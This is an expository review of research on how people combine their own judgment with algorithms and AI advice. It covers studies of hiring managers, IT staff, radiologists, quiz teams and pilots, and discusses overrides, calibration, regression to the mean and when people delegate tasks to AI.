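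Experts notice more of these "broken leg" cues than novices do, and are more confident acting on them. Arkes and Kajdasz report that letting people override predictions because of such cues generally lowers accuracy, because people overestimate how much the cues matter. But some cues do matter, so an override counts as a mistake only if the results are worse.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, compared results in this way at 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. An online test rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). Hiring managers saw the rating but could choose whomever they liked. Hoffman and colleagues judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. New workers stayed about 25% longer once a location had adopted the test,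 which suggests that the test contained useful information.

The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over another with a higher rating. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each has chosen a yellow over two greens, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have produced six, the maximum, so this manager's exception rate is one third. The average rate in the data was 22%.

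Among the 445 managers in the study, those who overruled the test more often hired workers who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays that were 6–7% shorter, even when Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location with similar applicants. These workers were no more productive per hour either, so managers did not seem to be trading length of stay for output. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew better, those who did so more often should have ended up with better workers.

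To check whether the green applicants managers rejected were unusually weak, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants who were passed over one month but started work in a later one. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. When managers had chosen a red, the greens they passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red, and the yellows about 12% longer. Any extra information the managers had was not leading them to better workers.

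The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would look like one who had overruled the test. The results held when the researchers looked only at cases with enough green applicants to fill every job, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain them. The study is good evidence that frequent overrides did harm in these firms, but it did not measure how skilled the managers were at hiring, so it does not show that experts' overrides do more harm than novices'.

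Overrides can work better when the decision is more complex or the person has richer information. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals provided useful information missing from CVs and other quantitative measures. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. A model given additional information became better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the others'. This suggests the successful judges were better at picking out what was relevant, although the sample is small.

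College advisers also seem to use information that algorithms lack. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a program at Georgia State University in which software flagged students at risk and advisers decided how to help them. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counseling. For five kinds of help, the advisers' choices were related to students' later results even after the researchers accounted for what an algorithm could have known. The researchers estimate that two thirds of all interventions were plausibly targeted using such extra knowledge. The advisers' notes mentioned money troubles and personal circumstances, which fits this interpretation.

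Schechtman and colleagues stress that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient evidence of expertise. An adviser who suggested career counseling only to students who were bound to do well would also pass, without helping anyone. The advisers were also choosing how to respond to an alert rather than overruling it. The program raised graduation rates at Georgia State, but the trial found no significant benefit at the ten other participating institutions.

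### Quiz players and pilots

Harmful rejections are easy to identify in a quiz because every question has a known answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied nine teams made up of 23 experienced quiz players, some of whom had appeared on national game shows. In the part of the game that tested advice, each team agreed on an answer before seeing the answers of two AI partners. The rates mentioned earlier, 3.9% for missed help and 1.7% for being misled, amount to roughly 20 and 10 of the study's 1,440 answers.

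These experts took most of the help they were offered. When they had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, which was about half the time, they adopted an AI answer in 96.3% of cases. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% before they saw the AI answers to 81.7% afterwards. Quiz players may find it easier to accept help than hiring managers do, because they usually know when they can't name a painting, while a hiring manager who judges applicants poorly may never find out.

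Teams were much more likely to miss helpful advice when one of their two AI partners agreed with their wrong answer. In those cases, they failed to switch to the other partner's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The paper calls this confirmation bias and suggests that strong teams were especially prone to it. But siding with two sources against one is sensible if all three are about equally reliable. The study also had no beginners for comparison. Across the nine teams, skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AI.

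An experiment with military pilots at first seems to show that experts avoid AI. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (*Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, 2024) asked 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators to identify targets in a simulated ground attack. On each of 64 trials, a human controller and an AI-equipped drone supplied conflicting images, and the participant had five seconds to choose one. The screen showed each source's reliability, which ranged from 20% to 90%.

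| Stated reliability | Students choosing the human's image | Operational aircrew choosing the human's image |
|---|---|---|
| Human more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Both equally reliable | 60% | 71% |
| AI more reliable | 37% | 28% |

When both sources were equally reliable, the operational group preferred the human, but its difference from the students could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). Even a real difference would not show under-reliance, because both sources had the same stated chance of being right. When the AI was more reliable, the operational group chose it 72% of the time and the students 63%, a difference that could also be due to chance. Across all trials with unequal reliability, the operational group followed the more reliable source significantly more often than the students did.

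The operational participants were also 14 years older on average, so their behavior may reflect age as well as expertise. People's preference for one source is weak evidence of how they will use its advice. In forecasting experiments, Himmelstein and Budescu (*Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, 2023) found that preferring human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how people used it.

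Other studies suggest the opposite of the baseball experiment. In the eardrum experiment, harmful rejection of correct advice became less common with experience. *Impact of intelligent decision aids on expert and novice decision-makers' judgments* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2004) found that decision aids reduced bias in experts' decisions but increased it in novices'. So expertise does not reliably make people reject good advice.

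### Why an expert might discount good advice

People know the reasons for their own opinions but often see only an advisor's conclusion. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger proposed this as an explanation for why people discount advice. It may affect experts more, because they have more reasons to draw on. Arkes and Kajdasz point out that an expert with a lot of information can find some evidence for almost any conclusion. Giving the machine's reasons can reduce the imbalance. The quiz teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI partner's explanation cited specific clues from the question.

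But privileged access cannot be the whole explanation. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the choice was between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 12% chose the participant's, compared with 34% who chose their own when that was the alternative. They chose before making an estimate or seeing the information they would base it on, so they had no reasons of their own yet and just expected to do better than other people.

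Overprecision, or being too sure that one's answer is correct, has a similar effect. Someone who is right 70% of the time but thinks they are right 90% of the time will see no reason to follow a system that is right 80% of the time. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a 2025 article on overconfidence among national security officials, explains why a single judgment cannot reveal overprecision. A general who gives a 70% chance of victory and then loses may have judged badly or been unlucky, so the article recommends evaluating many judgments together.

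In a study described by Arkes and Kajdasz, 198 physicians estimated measures of their patients' heart function before inserting a catheter that would reveal the true values. The more experienced physicians were more confident but no more accurate. By contrast, Canadian intelligence analysts' confidence matched their accuracy well when they forecast events in regions they had studied for a long time. Colleagues and superiors reviewed their forecasts, and each question had a clear outcome that the analysts could learn from.

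Sieck and Arkes tested whether overconfidence causes people to neglect advice. They asked students to judge whether prospective jurors favored physician-assisted suicide, and let them consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. Students rarely consulted it, were less accurate than it was, and were highly overconfident. In the last of three experiments, detailed feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy made students less overconfident. They then used the equation more and made better judgments. This supports the idea that overconfidence is a cause of under-reliance on advice, but the participants were not experts, so the study does not show that experts are more overconfident.

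People may also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than their own. Logg and colleagues describe research by Berkeley Dietvorst and others in which people became less likely to choose an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it was more accurate than they were. An expert can recognize errors that a novice would miss, so may stop trusting a useful system sooner. But this cannot explain the national security professionals' behavior, because they had no record of the advisor's mistakes.

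It may explain some of what the quiz players did. In another part of the game, AI partners could answer without permission, and teams could mute them for the rest of the match. One AI interrupted a question about an artwork to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Teams muted their partners too late more often than too early, but the early mutes came almost ten questions too soon on average. Eight of the nine teams still scored more points by muting their partners than they would have by leaving them active. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and missed points that its AI partners could have won.

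## Does more expertise make a person and a machine better together?

A supervisor who catches more of a system's errors may also reject more of its good advice, so counting only one kind of mistake can't show whether expertise improves their joint performance. Two experiments that measured joint performance seem to disagree. In one, IT support staff with moderate experience gained the most from an automated tool, while in the other, radiologists' experience did not predict who gained.

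### Ability and aversion

Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, argue that experience makes people better at judging whether an algorithm's advice is right, because they know the context and notice details that the algorithm lacks. But it also makes them more reluctant to accept advice, even when the advice is right. Allen and Choudhury expect the ability to judge advice to grow quickly at first and then level off, as skills learned on the job usually do, while reluctance keeps growing. The gain from a tool should therefore rise with experience and then fall.

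Suppose, with invented figures, that better judgment adds 10 percentage points to a worker's success rate with a tool in years 1–3, 6 points in years 4–6, 3 in years 7–9 and 1 in years 10–12. If growing reluctance subtracts 4 points in each period, the total gain is 6 points after three years, 8 after six, 7 after nine and 4 after twelve.

The peak depends on those assumptions. If reluctance leveled off as quickly as ability, the gain might never fall. Allen and Choudhury's evidence that reluctance grows comes partly from the baseball and national security experiments, but each compared a more knowledgeable group with a less knowledgeable one, so they couldn't reveal a peak between the two.

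### IT workers and a tool that makes repairs

Allen and Choudhury tested their theory at a large Indian technology company, whose IT staff spend about a quarter of their day on help tickets, such as requests to reset a password. The company has more than 7,000 runbooks, which are sets of instructions for solving these problems, and finding the right one can take half an hour. A new tool used the text of each ticket to list the most likely runbooks. The worker chose one and checked details such as the server address, then the tool carried out the instructions. Accepting a suggestion therefore meant delegating the repair as well as taking advice.

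The company ran the experiment with 153 workers, who had up to 15 years of IT experience. After an hour of training, each had four hours to resolve eight tickets, four by hand and four with the tool. For most workers, the two sets contained the same four problems with small changes, such as a different user, so the researchers could compare each worker's results with and without the tool. The tool's top suggestion was right for about 90% of tickets, but nobody told the workers this.

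Workers resolved 70.3% of tickets with the tool and 68.0% by hand, a difference that could be due to chance. But the tool's effect varied greatly with experience. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of tickets resolved.

| Years of IT experience | Workers | Effect of the tool, all tickets | Effect of the tool, only problems seen for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 45 | −21 | −29 |
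| Over 3, up to 6 | 44 | +16 | −1 |
| Over 6, up to 9 | 26 | +20 | +21 |
| Over 9 | 38 | −5 | +5 |

When all tickets are included, the losses of the least experienced workers and the gains of the two middle groups are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The last column removes any benefit from having seen the same problem before. Allen and Choudhury say this column confirms the main result, but it also weakens it, because the gain for workers with three to six years of experience disappears and the 16-point gap between the last two groups could be due to chance. The evidence that novices did worse with the tool is good. The evidence that veterans gained less than their juniors depends more on the repeated tickets, although the finding held up in other checks, including an analysis of mid-level staff alone.

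Log files show that workers using the tool rejected a right top suggestion on 14.2% of tickets and a wrong one on 3.6%, so about 87 rejections did harm and 22 helped. Workers overrode 37% of wrong suggestions and 16% of right ones, a ratio of 2.3. Because the top suggestion was right on 90.2% of tickets, that ratio would have to be above 9 for overrides to help more often than they harmed. Workers chose the right runbook for 79.6% of tickets, and would have done better by always taking the top suggestion.

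In 79% of the harmful rejections, the worker "released" the ticket, leaving it for someone to resolve by hand later. Both the least and the most experienced workers did this often. The experiment counted released tickets as unresolved, although in ordinary work they would only have been delayed. Its performance measure therefore reflects both willingness to use the tool and the quality of the repairs.

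Allen and Choudhury argue that novices and veterans released tickets for different reasons. The tickets novices released took colleagues about nine minutes longer to resolve than the ones novices attempted, which suggests that novices were avoiding hard problems. The tickets veterans released took no longer than the ones they attempted. Among attempted tickets, success with the tool rose steadily with experience. But workers chose which tickets to attempt, so the success rates don't show how well veterans would have done with the ones they released.

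Interviews supported this explanation. Junior staff said they released tickets they did not understand because they thought it would be easier to do the repair by hand than to correct a failed one. They also did not know the tool's accuracy, so they could not compare it with their own. Senior staff were more likely to recognize the runbook, but they doubted that a short label such as "Start AWS Cluster" gave them enough information to run it safely. They also felt responsible for the consequences. One described the risk of bringing down a key server and added, "An inexperienced employee will never think like that."

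Allen and Choudhury call this aversion, but some of it may have been sensible caution. An outage can do far more harm than a delayed ticket, but the experiment counted only resolved tickets. Someone who always accepted the top suggestion would have run the wrong repair about one time in ten. Veterans may also have had less to gain from the tool, since more experienced workers tended to succeed more often by hand, although that trend could be due to chance.

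### Radiologists who gained and radiologists who lost

Yu and colleagues found no such pattern with experience among their 140 radiologists. Each radiologist read 60 of the study's 324 patient cases. For each chest X-ray, they estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a broken rib. Error was the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the average estimate of five specialists. A radiologist's gain was the reduction in average error when the screen also showed the AI's probabilities.

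With AI, the change in individual radiologists' error ranged from a reduction of 1.4 points to an increase of 1.3, while their error without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. In Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?*, co-author Pranav Rajpurkar calls for AI systems tailored to individual doctors. Tailoring requires knowing who will benefit, but experience, specialization and past use of AI tools did not predict this, even when Yu and colleagues combined them. Average error fell by 0.07 points among the radiologists they predicted would benefit more and by 0.09 among those they predicted would benefit less. The researchers therefore suggest testing how each radiologist responds to the software before deciding whether to provide it.

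Radiologists who were the most accurate alone were also the most accurate with AI. Yu and colleagues divided the results into five groups by accuracy without AI. With AI, the average error was 8.0 points in the best group and 14.9 in the worst.

The AI's effect on radiologists' error depended on how accurate it was in each case. When the probability it gave was within 20 points of the specialists' average, it reduced their error by 0.7 points. In the rare cases where it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by almost 17 points.

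### Why weak performers can seem to gain the most

Studies sometimes find that AI helps weak performers more than strong ones. Regression to the mean can produce this result even when AI has no effect.

Suppose two equally skilled radiologists each get 8 out of 10 scans right on average. Reading alone, one is unlucky and gets 6 right, and the other is lucky and gets 10. Both then reread the scans with software that has no effect on their accuracy. There is no reason to think either one's luck will repeat, so each can expect to get about 8 right. The software would then seem to have gained the "weak" radiologist two correct answers and lost the "strong" one two.

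This happens because the first score both labels the radiologist as weak or strong and serves as the starting point for measuring improvement. On a separate set of scans, both radiologists would average 8 with or without the software, so neither would seem to have gained.

The more luck there is in the scores, the stronger the illusion. Suppose skill has no real effect on the gain. Let *S* be the variance, a measure of spread, in radiologists' true error rates, and let *L* be the extra variance that luck adds to their measured errors. A straight line relating gain to measured error should have a slope of zero, but using the same scores twice gives it a slope of

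*L*/(*S* + *L*)

If luck accounts for 30% of the variance in measured errors, each extra point of error will seem to bring 0.3 points of gain. Yu and colleagues produced a spurious slope of 0.31.

Regression to the mean can make AI seem to narrow skill gaps when researchers sort people by their unaided scores and then measure improvement from those same scores. Grouping people by something fixed beforehand avoids this problem. The aneurysm study grouped readers by training, so regression to the mean does not explain why residents gained the most. A control group also helps, because if low scorers improve more with AI than equally low scorers who repeat the task without it, regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation.

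### How radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger experiment from which Yu and colleagues took their data. In it, 227 radiologists saw each X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

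The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities reduced the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, so they did pay attention to it, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

Gains and losses canceled out in the average. Radiologists who saw the AI's probability did better when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the probability also helped radiologists who were unsure, while those who had been confident that a finding was absent did worse.

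To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who updates odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, and new evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log(factor from the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from one's own reading)

The ideal reasoner gives both sources full weight, so *b* and *d* are 1, but counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. In the version of the model that best fit the data, the radiologists' *b* was 0.26 and their *d* was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

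An invented case shows how these mistakes interact. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 20%. The AI's output, taken alone, would multiply the odds by 4. If that output is based on something the radiologist missed, the odds should rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist goes up to only about 30%, which is too low. But if the output is based on the same shadow, it adds nothing new and the probability should stay at 20%, so 30% is too high.

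Giving the AI too little weight would by itself only reduce the benefit, but ignoring the overlap can make the radiologist less accurate than before. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, while the ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

Both mistakes come from misjudging how much a program's opinion adds to one's own, not from a lack of knowledge about chest X-rays. Radiologists get little practice at this judgment when they read scans alone, which may be why years of experience did not predict who gained. Past use of AI tools did not predict it either, but Yu and colleagues compared only radiologists who had used such tools with those who had not, which shows little about how much practice they had.

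Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, depending on the AI's prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist working with the AI. They measured accuracy by agreement with the five specialists rather than with a confirmed diagnosis, but the main results held under several other definitions of the right answer.

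### When a pair beats the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI to people working alone, and to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The table gives the differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring systems can be compared.

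| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It outperformed both only where people were better than the AI to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. To improve on that, people had to be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong AI answer as to replace a right one with a wrong one. They did this when classifying birds, scoring 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel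 reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. Regression to the mean would not explain the advantage, because if people had beaten the AI partly by luck, their unaided score would be inflated and the combination would look worse by comparison than it was.

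Participants' expertise made no difference on average. Experts and non-experts working with AI both performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Relative skill can still matter, because a professional can be less accurate than an AI system and a layperson can be more accurate, as the online workers who classified birds were. As AI gets better, an expert who could improve a 2021 system's results may make a 2026 system's results worse.

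In more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, a program classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and passed the rest to people. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, AI-written summaries that people edited scored 5.5 out of 7, slightly below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote by themselves. Three experiments are too few to show whether dividing the work generally helps.

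Another option is to collect separate judgments from people and AI systems and combine them. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI tended to make different errors. If a fixed rule is used to combine the judgments, doctors don't have to work out how much the AI's opinion adds to their own.

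### Could the peak and the null result both be right?

Yu and colleagues compared radiologists who had up to six years of experience with those who had more, and fitted a straight line relating skill to gain. Neither method is good at detecting a peak in the middle. If Allen and Choudhury had split the IT workers at six years, the less experienced half would have combined a group that lost 21 points with one that gained 16, for an average loss of about 3 points. The more experienced half would have had an average gain of about 5. Given the published standard errors, that difference could be due to chance, so the split would have hidden the peak in their data.

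The radiologists' results are only weak evidence that AI helps people of intermediate skill most, but they are a reason to test for that pattern. Yu and colleagues divided the radiologists into five groups by their accuracy without AI. With AI, the middle group reduced its error by 0.59 points (95% interval 0.29 to 0.88). The most and least accurate groups both did slightly worse, although those changes could be due to chance. On a second measure of accuracy, the best radiologists also improved with AI.

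All the radiologists were qualified, while some of the IT workers had barely started their careers, so the radiology study may have included nobody comparable to the IT novices who could not tell whether a suggestion made sense. The IT veterans worried about crashing live systems, whereas the radiologists were reading old cases with no patient at risk. Radiologists could also adjust an estimate by a few points, but IT workers had to either run a repair or not, so even mild doubt could lead them to refuse it.

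Years of experience may also be a poor measure of what affects how much people gain from AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Martin (2026) in which people with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. If experience improves those beliefs in some people but only makes others more confident, its average effect on the gain could be close to zero.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving trainees and veterans the same tool, measuring their skill on one set of cases and their gain from the tool on another, and holding only some participants accountable for the consequences. If veterans gained less only when they were accountable, responsibility would explain their refusals better than expertise itself.

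## How does knowing one's own ability affect the decision to delegate?

People deciding whether to delegate a task have to estimate how well they and the system would each do it. A novice who overrates their own skill and an expert who underrates a good system will both keep work they should hand over, but they need to learn different things. People who judge their own ability accurately tend to gain more from AI, but to divide work well they also need to know which individual cases they are likely to get wrong.

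### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated factory

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how operators of a simulated pasteurization plant chose between automatic and manual control. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe a later version of the plant, which processed orange juice. Operators controlled the juice pump, steam pump and heater, and could switch between automatic and manual control at any time. They tried to produce as much as possible without burning juice or having to recycle it.

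*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the plant. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand, while brief and continuous faults disrupted it. A fault affected trust over several trials. Operators used the automation more when their trust exceeded their self-confidence. A statistical model based on the two ratings and each operator's general leaning towards automatic or manual control explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in their use of the three controllers. The leanings account for some of that, so the comparison between trust and self-confidence explains less by itself.

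Gao and Lee modeled how this comparison changes over time:

new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × current belief about the automation's ability

Self-confidence follows the same rule, but is based on operators' beliefs about their own ability. The smaller *s* is, the longer old impressions last. Operators switch to automatic control only when their trust exceeds their self-confidence by more than a threshold, and back to manual only when their self-confidence exceeds their trust by more than that threshold. The full model also includes random variation.

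Suppose an operator's trust is 0.8 and self-confidence is 0.5. Gao and Lee used 0.5 for *s* and about 0.27 for the threshold. A fault cuts the automation's ability to 0.1, and the operator notices immediately. Trust falls to 0.45, then 0.28, then 0.19. Trust is below self-confidence after one step, but the operator takes over only after three, when the difference between them passes the threshold. If an engineer then restores the automation's ability to 0.8, the operator needs five more steps to switch back to the automation.

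The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how 24 people used the automation in a later experiment. Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to fit these data, so the result is not an independent test. But the threshold explains why participants usually spent an entire four-minute trial in one mode.

Delegation also affects what people can learn about their own skill and about the automation. Operators can see how well they run the plant by hand only while they are doing it, so someone who always delegates may go on relying on an outdated estimate of their own skill. Similarly, people can judge some automation only by using it. Gao and Lee give the example of a photocopier's sorting function. An expert who starts out trusting such a tool less than themselves may never see the evidence that would change their mind.

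Later experiments support the idea that people weigh their trust in automation against their self-confidence when deciding whether to use it, but they also suggest that self-confidence can have little to do with skill. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) had about 150 students match package barcodes while dispatching trucks as they filled up. Students had two chances to turn on an alert for full trucks, which was right on 13 of every 15 trials. Self-confidence exceeded trust most among students who declined the alert both times and least among those who accepted it both times. Students rated both after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their choices.

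Students dispatched fewer trucks on time when the barcodes were harder to match (57%, compared with 63%), but their self-confidence did not fall significantly and they did not use the alert more. In another of Patton's experiments, 50 people tried to spot which of several ships was following theirs. An automated aid raised their accuracy from 26% to 43%, but people who did badly without it were no more likely to turn it on (the correlation was .007). Each person had only 16 unaided trials, which give a rough measure of skill, so a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed.

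People's beliefs about the machine may affect delegation more than their self-confidence does. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people were asked to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images with the same simulated AI, whose accuracy differed between tasks. Delegation depended mainly on how accurate people believed the AI was. Among people with the same beliefs about the AI, those who were more self-confident delegated less.

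Those beliefs changed slowly, as trust did in the pasteurization plant. People adjusted them about half as much as the evidence warranted. People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted one 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who has seen a chatbot correct grammar well may therefore let it plan a trip without evidence that it can.

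### What calibration is worth

Suppose two people are each right on 60% of cases, but one is 60% confident on average and the other is 85% confident. Both know that a tool is right 75% of the time, and each will delegate to it if they think it is more accurate than they are. The well-calibrated person delegates and gets 75 of 100 cases right. The overconfident person keeps the work and gets 60 right. Since they are equally skilled, the 15-case difference is due entirely to overconfidence.

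Underconfidence can also reduce accuracy. Someone who is right 85% of the time but only 60% confident would hand the work to the same tool and get 10 fewer answers right per 100. But misjudging one's own accuracy leads to the wrong choice only when the tool's accuracy lies between the person's real accuracy and their confidence. Both people in the first example would delegate to a tool that was right 90% of the time, and neither would delegate to one that was right 50% of the time.

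In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested the value of calibration with a task that needs no training. They showed 732 US residents photographs of 160 faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Half of the people pictured were aged 16 to 19 and half were 23 to 26. The researchers randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's probability for half of the faces. They told these participants that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best, and that its probabilities were calibrated.

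From the faces that participants judged without AI, the researchers measured:

ability = expected share of correct choices

calibration = −|average confidence − ability|

A probability above 50% counts as choosing "over 21", so someone who gives 30% has chosen "under 21" with 70% confidence. Perfect calibration scores 0, and larger gaps give more negative scores. The two people in the example both have an ability of 0.60, but their calibration scores are 0 and −0.25.

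Without AI, about 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. Accuracy was 65.5% without AI and 6.9 points higher with it. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more from AI, or 20% of the average gain. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, that the published regression implies for people one standard deviation above or below average in ability and calibration.

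| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ability** | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| **High ability** | 5.4 | 2.7 |

People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most. Overconfidence and underconfidence did harm in different cases. More confident participants did relatively worse on faces that the AI got right, and less confident participants did relatively worse on faces that it got wrong.

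Caplin and colleagues measured ability and the gain from AI on different faces, which avoids the false effect that regression to the mean can create. Calibration also made no clear difference to accuracy among people who had no help from the AI, so it was probably not just a proxy for skill. But the researchers could not assign calibration at random, and well-calibrated people may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read the instructions. Participants also took advice from the AI rather than delegating to it. Of those who had its help, 68% did worse than they would have by copying its answers.

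### Which cases to hand over

Someone can be perfectly calibrated on average without knowing which of their answers are right. If they are 60% confident about every face and get 60% right, their calibration error is 0, but they can't tell which faces to leave to the AI.

Suppose someone has 100 images to classify and gets 90% of the 60 easy ones right but only 50% of the 40 hard ones. An AI system gets 77% of each kind right. If the person delegates the 40 hard images, they can expect about 85 correct answers. If they instead delegate 40 images at random, they can expect about 75.

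In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to sort 100 images into categories, with ten options for each image and five cents for each correct answer. One group could delegate any image to an AI system. They knew its overall accuracy but did not see its answers. In another arrangement, the AI passed an image to people whenever its confidence score was below 71.7%, people's average accuracy.

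| Arrangement | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that passed uncertain images to people | 87.0% |

The difference between the top two rows could be due to chance. When people could choose whether to delegate, they did so sensibly among the easier images, delegating the harder ones in that group more often. But among the 41 images that fewer than 70% of people had classified correctly when working alone, difficulty had no clear effect on how often people delegated.

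In a second experiment with 453 workers, participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate every image they rated below 4, and the software did this automatically for another group. Delegation rose from 13% of images without advice to about 34% in both groups. Accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% and 77.5% in the two groups, about the same as the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to delegate but did not know which images they would get wrong.

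Participants did have some idea of when they were right, however. Those without advice were right on 87% of the images they kept with a certainty of 4, but on only 43% of those they kept with a certainty of 1. The researchers calculate that either the person or the AI was right on 89.9% of images. Since people alone were right on 71.7%, the AI must have been right on about 64% of the images they missed, compared with 77% overall. Delegating those images would therefore have helped less than the AI's overall accuracy suggests, but someone who delegated exactly the images they would have got wrong could still have reached almost 90% accuracy.

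Feedback did not help in a later experiment, in which 141 people saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after each image. They delegated 12.4% of images, compared with 12.0% for people without feedback, and were no more accurate. Both groups got only slightly more than half of the images right, but at least half of the people in each group delegated no more than 1% of them. These people may have been reluctant to delegate, or may not have been paying much attention. Poor judgment of which images are hard does not fully explain why they delegated so few.

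### When better self-knowledge doesn't improve decisions

Helping people judge their own ability more accurately does not necessarily improve how they delegate. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on AI. A tutorial made their self-assessments more accurate but did not significantly improve their reliance or performance. People who had underestimated themselves also judged themselves more accurately after the tutorial, but they then relied on the AI less appropriately and performed significantly worse.

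One possible explanation is that they had underestimated both themselves and the AI, and the two errors had offset each other. Suppose someone who is right 60% of the time thinks they are right 50% of the time, and thinks a tool that is right 75% of the time is right only 55% of the time. They correctly delegate to the tool. If a tutorial corrects only their belief about themselves, they will stop delegating and get 15 fewer answers right per 100.

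Other evidence is more encouraging. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites an experiment in which better-calibrated self-confidence led to more rational reliance and better results. Calibration training may still be useful, but the findings of He et al. are a reason to test its effect on decisions as well as on self-assessments.

### Are the least skilled also the least aware of it?

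Caplin and colleagues found that the least able participants were also among the least calibrated, which resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did badly on tests of logic, grammar and humor greatly overestimated how they compared with others, while people who did well slightly underestimated themselves. Kruger and Dunning argued that recognizing good performance takes the same skills as producing it. If they are right, novices, who have the most to gain from delegating, are the least likely to realize it.

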